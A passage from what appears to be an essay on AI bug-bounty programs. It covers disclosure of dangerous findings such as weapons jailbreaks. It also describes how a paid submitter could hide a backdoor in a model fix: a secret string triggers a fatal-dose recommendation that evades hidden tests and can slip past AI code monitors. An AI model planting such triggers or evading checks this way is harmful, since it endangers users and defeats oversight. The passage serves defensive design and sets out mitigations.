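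The submitted code may reveal even more. A group function that recognises requests about a nerve agent might contain a list of the agent's ingredients, and a fix trained on detailed examples might repeat them. For such reports, the owner should publish neither g nor h, and should avoid announcing the gain next to a description of the group.

Companies can also use secrecy to bury embarrassing findings. Kenway and colleagues found that bug bounty platforms usually let the target organisation keep a report private, and that the platforms' business models favour the organisations that pay them. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, reports that the group recommends guaranteeing some public disclosure. Twitter and the Bias Buccaneers let participants publish after a set time without asking permission. That suits findings about a biased image cropper, but for a weapons jailbreak,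 the model's owner could withhold the prompts and publish on the same timetable that the failure existed, how often it occurred and when it was repaired.

### Backdoors in submitted fixes

A stranger who is paid to supply part of a model can also hide harmful behavior in it. Suppose a fix makes the model answer medical questions well, except that the model recommends a fatal dose whenever the prompt contains a particular string of random characters. No hidden test prompt contains that string, so the fix has the same measured gain as one without the hidden behavior, and the program merges it and pays the attacker.

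The backdoor can work on every topic, not just within the reported group, even though ListUpdate uses h only when g returns 1. The attacker also writes g, and can make it return 1 both for medical questions and for any prompt with the secret string. The guarantee still holds, because average loss has fallen on ordinary inputs.

More testing won't find a random string. Restricting what submitters may supply is more promising. If h has to come from the owner's list of standard fixes, a malicious group function can at worst send people to the wrong item on that list. Training g from a reporter's examples, with the tool that Globus-Harris and colleagues suggested, would also keep a stranger's code out of the model. The examples could still be poisoned, but the owner can read them and run the trained g on ordinary traffic to see whether it matches anything outside the group the reporter described.

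If the owner accepts outside code, the review that Chen and colleagues used for their agents is a good example to follow. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data and shortcuts, and another rejected code that did anything materially different from the description. Approval applied only to that exact version, so a later edit needed a new review. A monitor can miss a well-hidden trigger, particularly one stored in a model's weights instead of its code.

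Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend that participants in an open competition sign a legal agreement. An owner could also hold back part of each payment for some months. Neither measure would stop an attacker who cares more about the backdoor than the bounty, so fixes for dangerous topics should come from people the owner has vetted or from the owner's own training runs.
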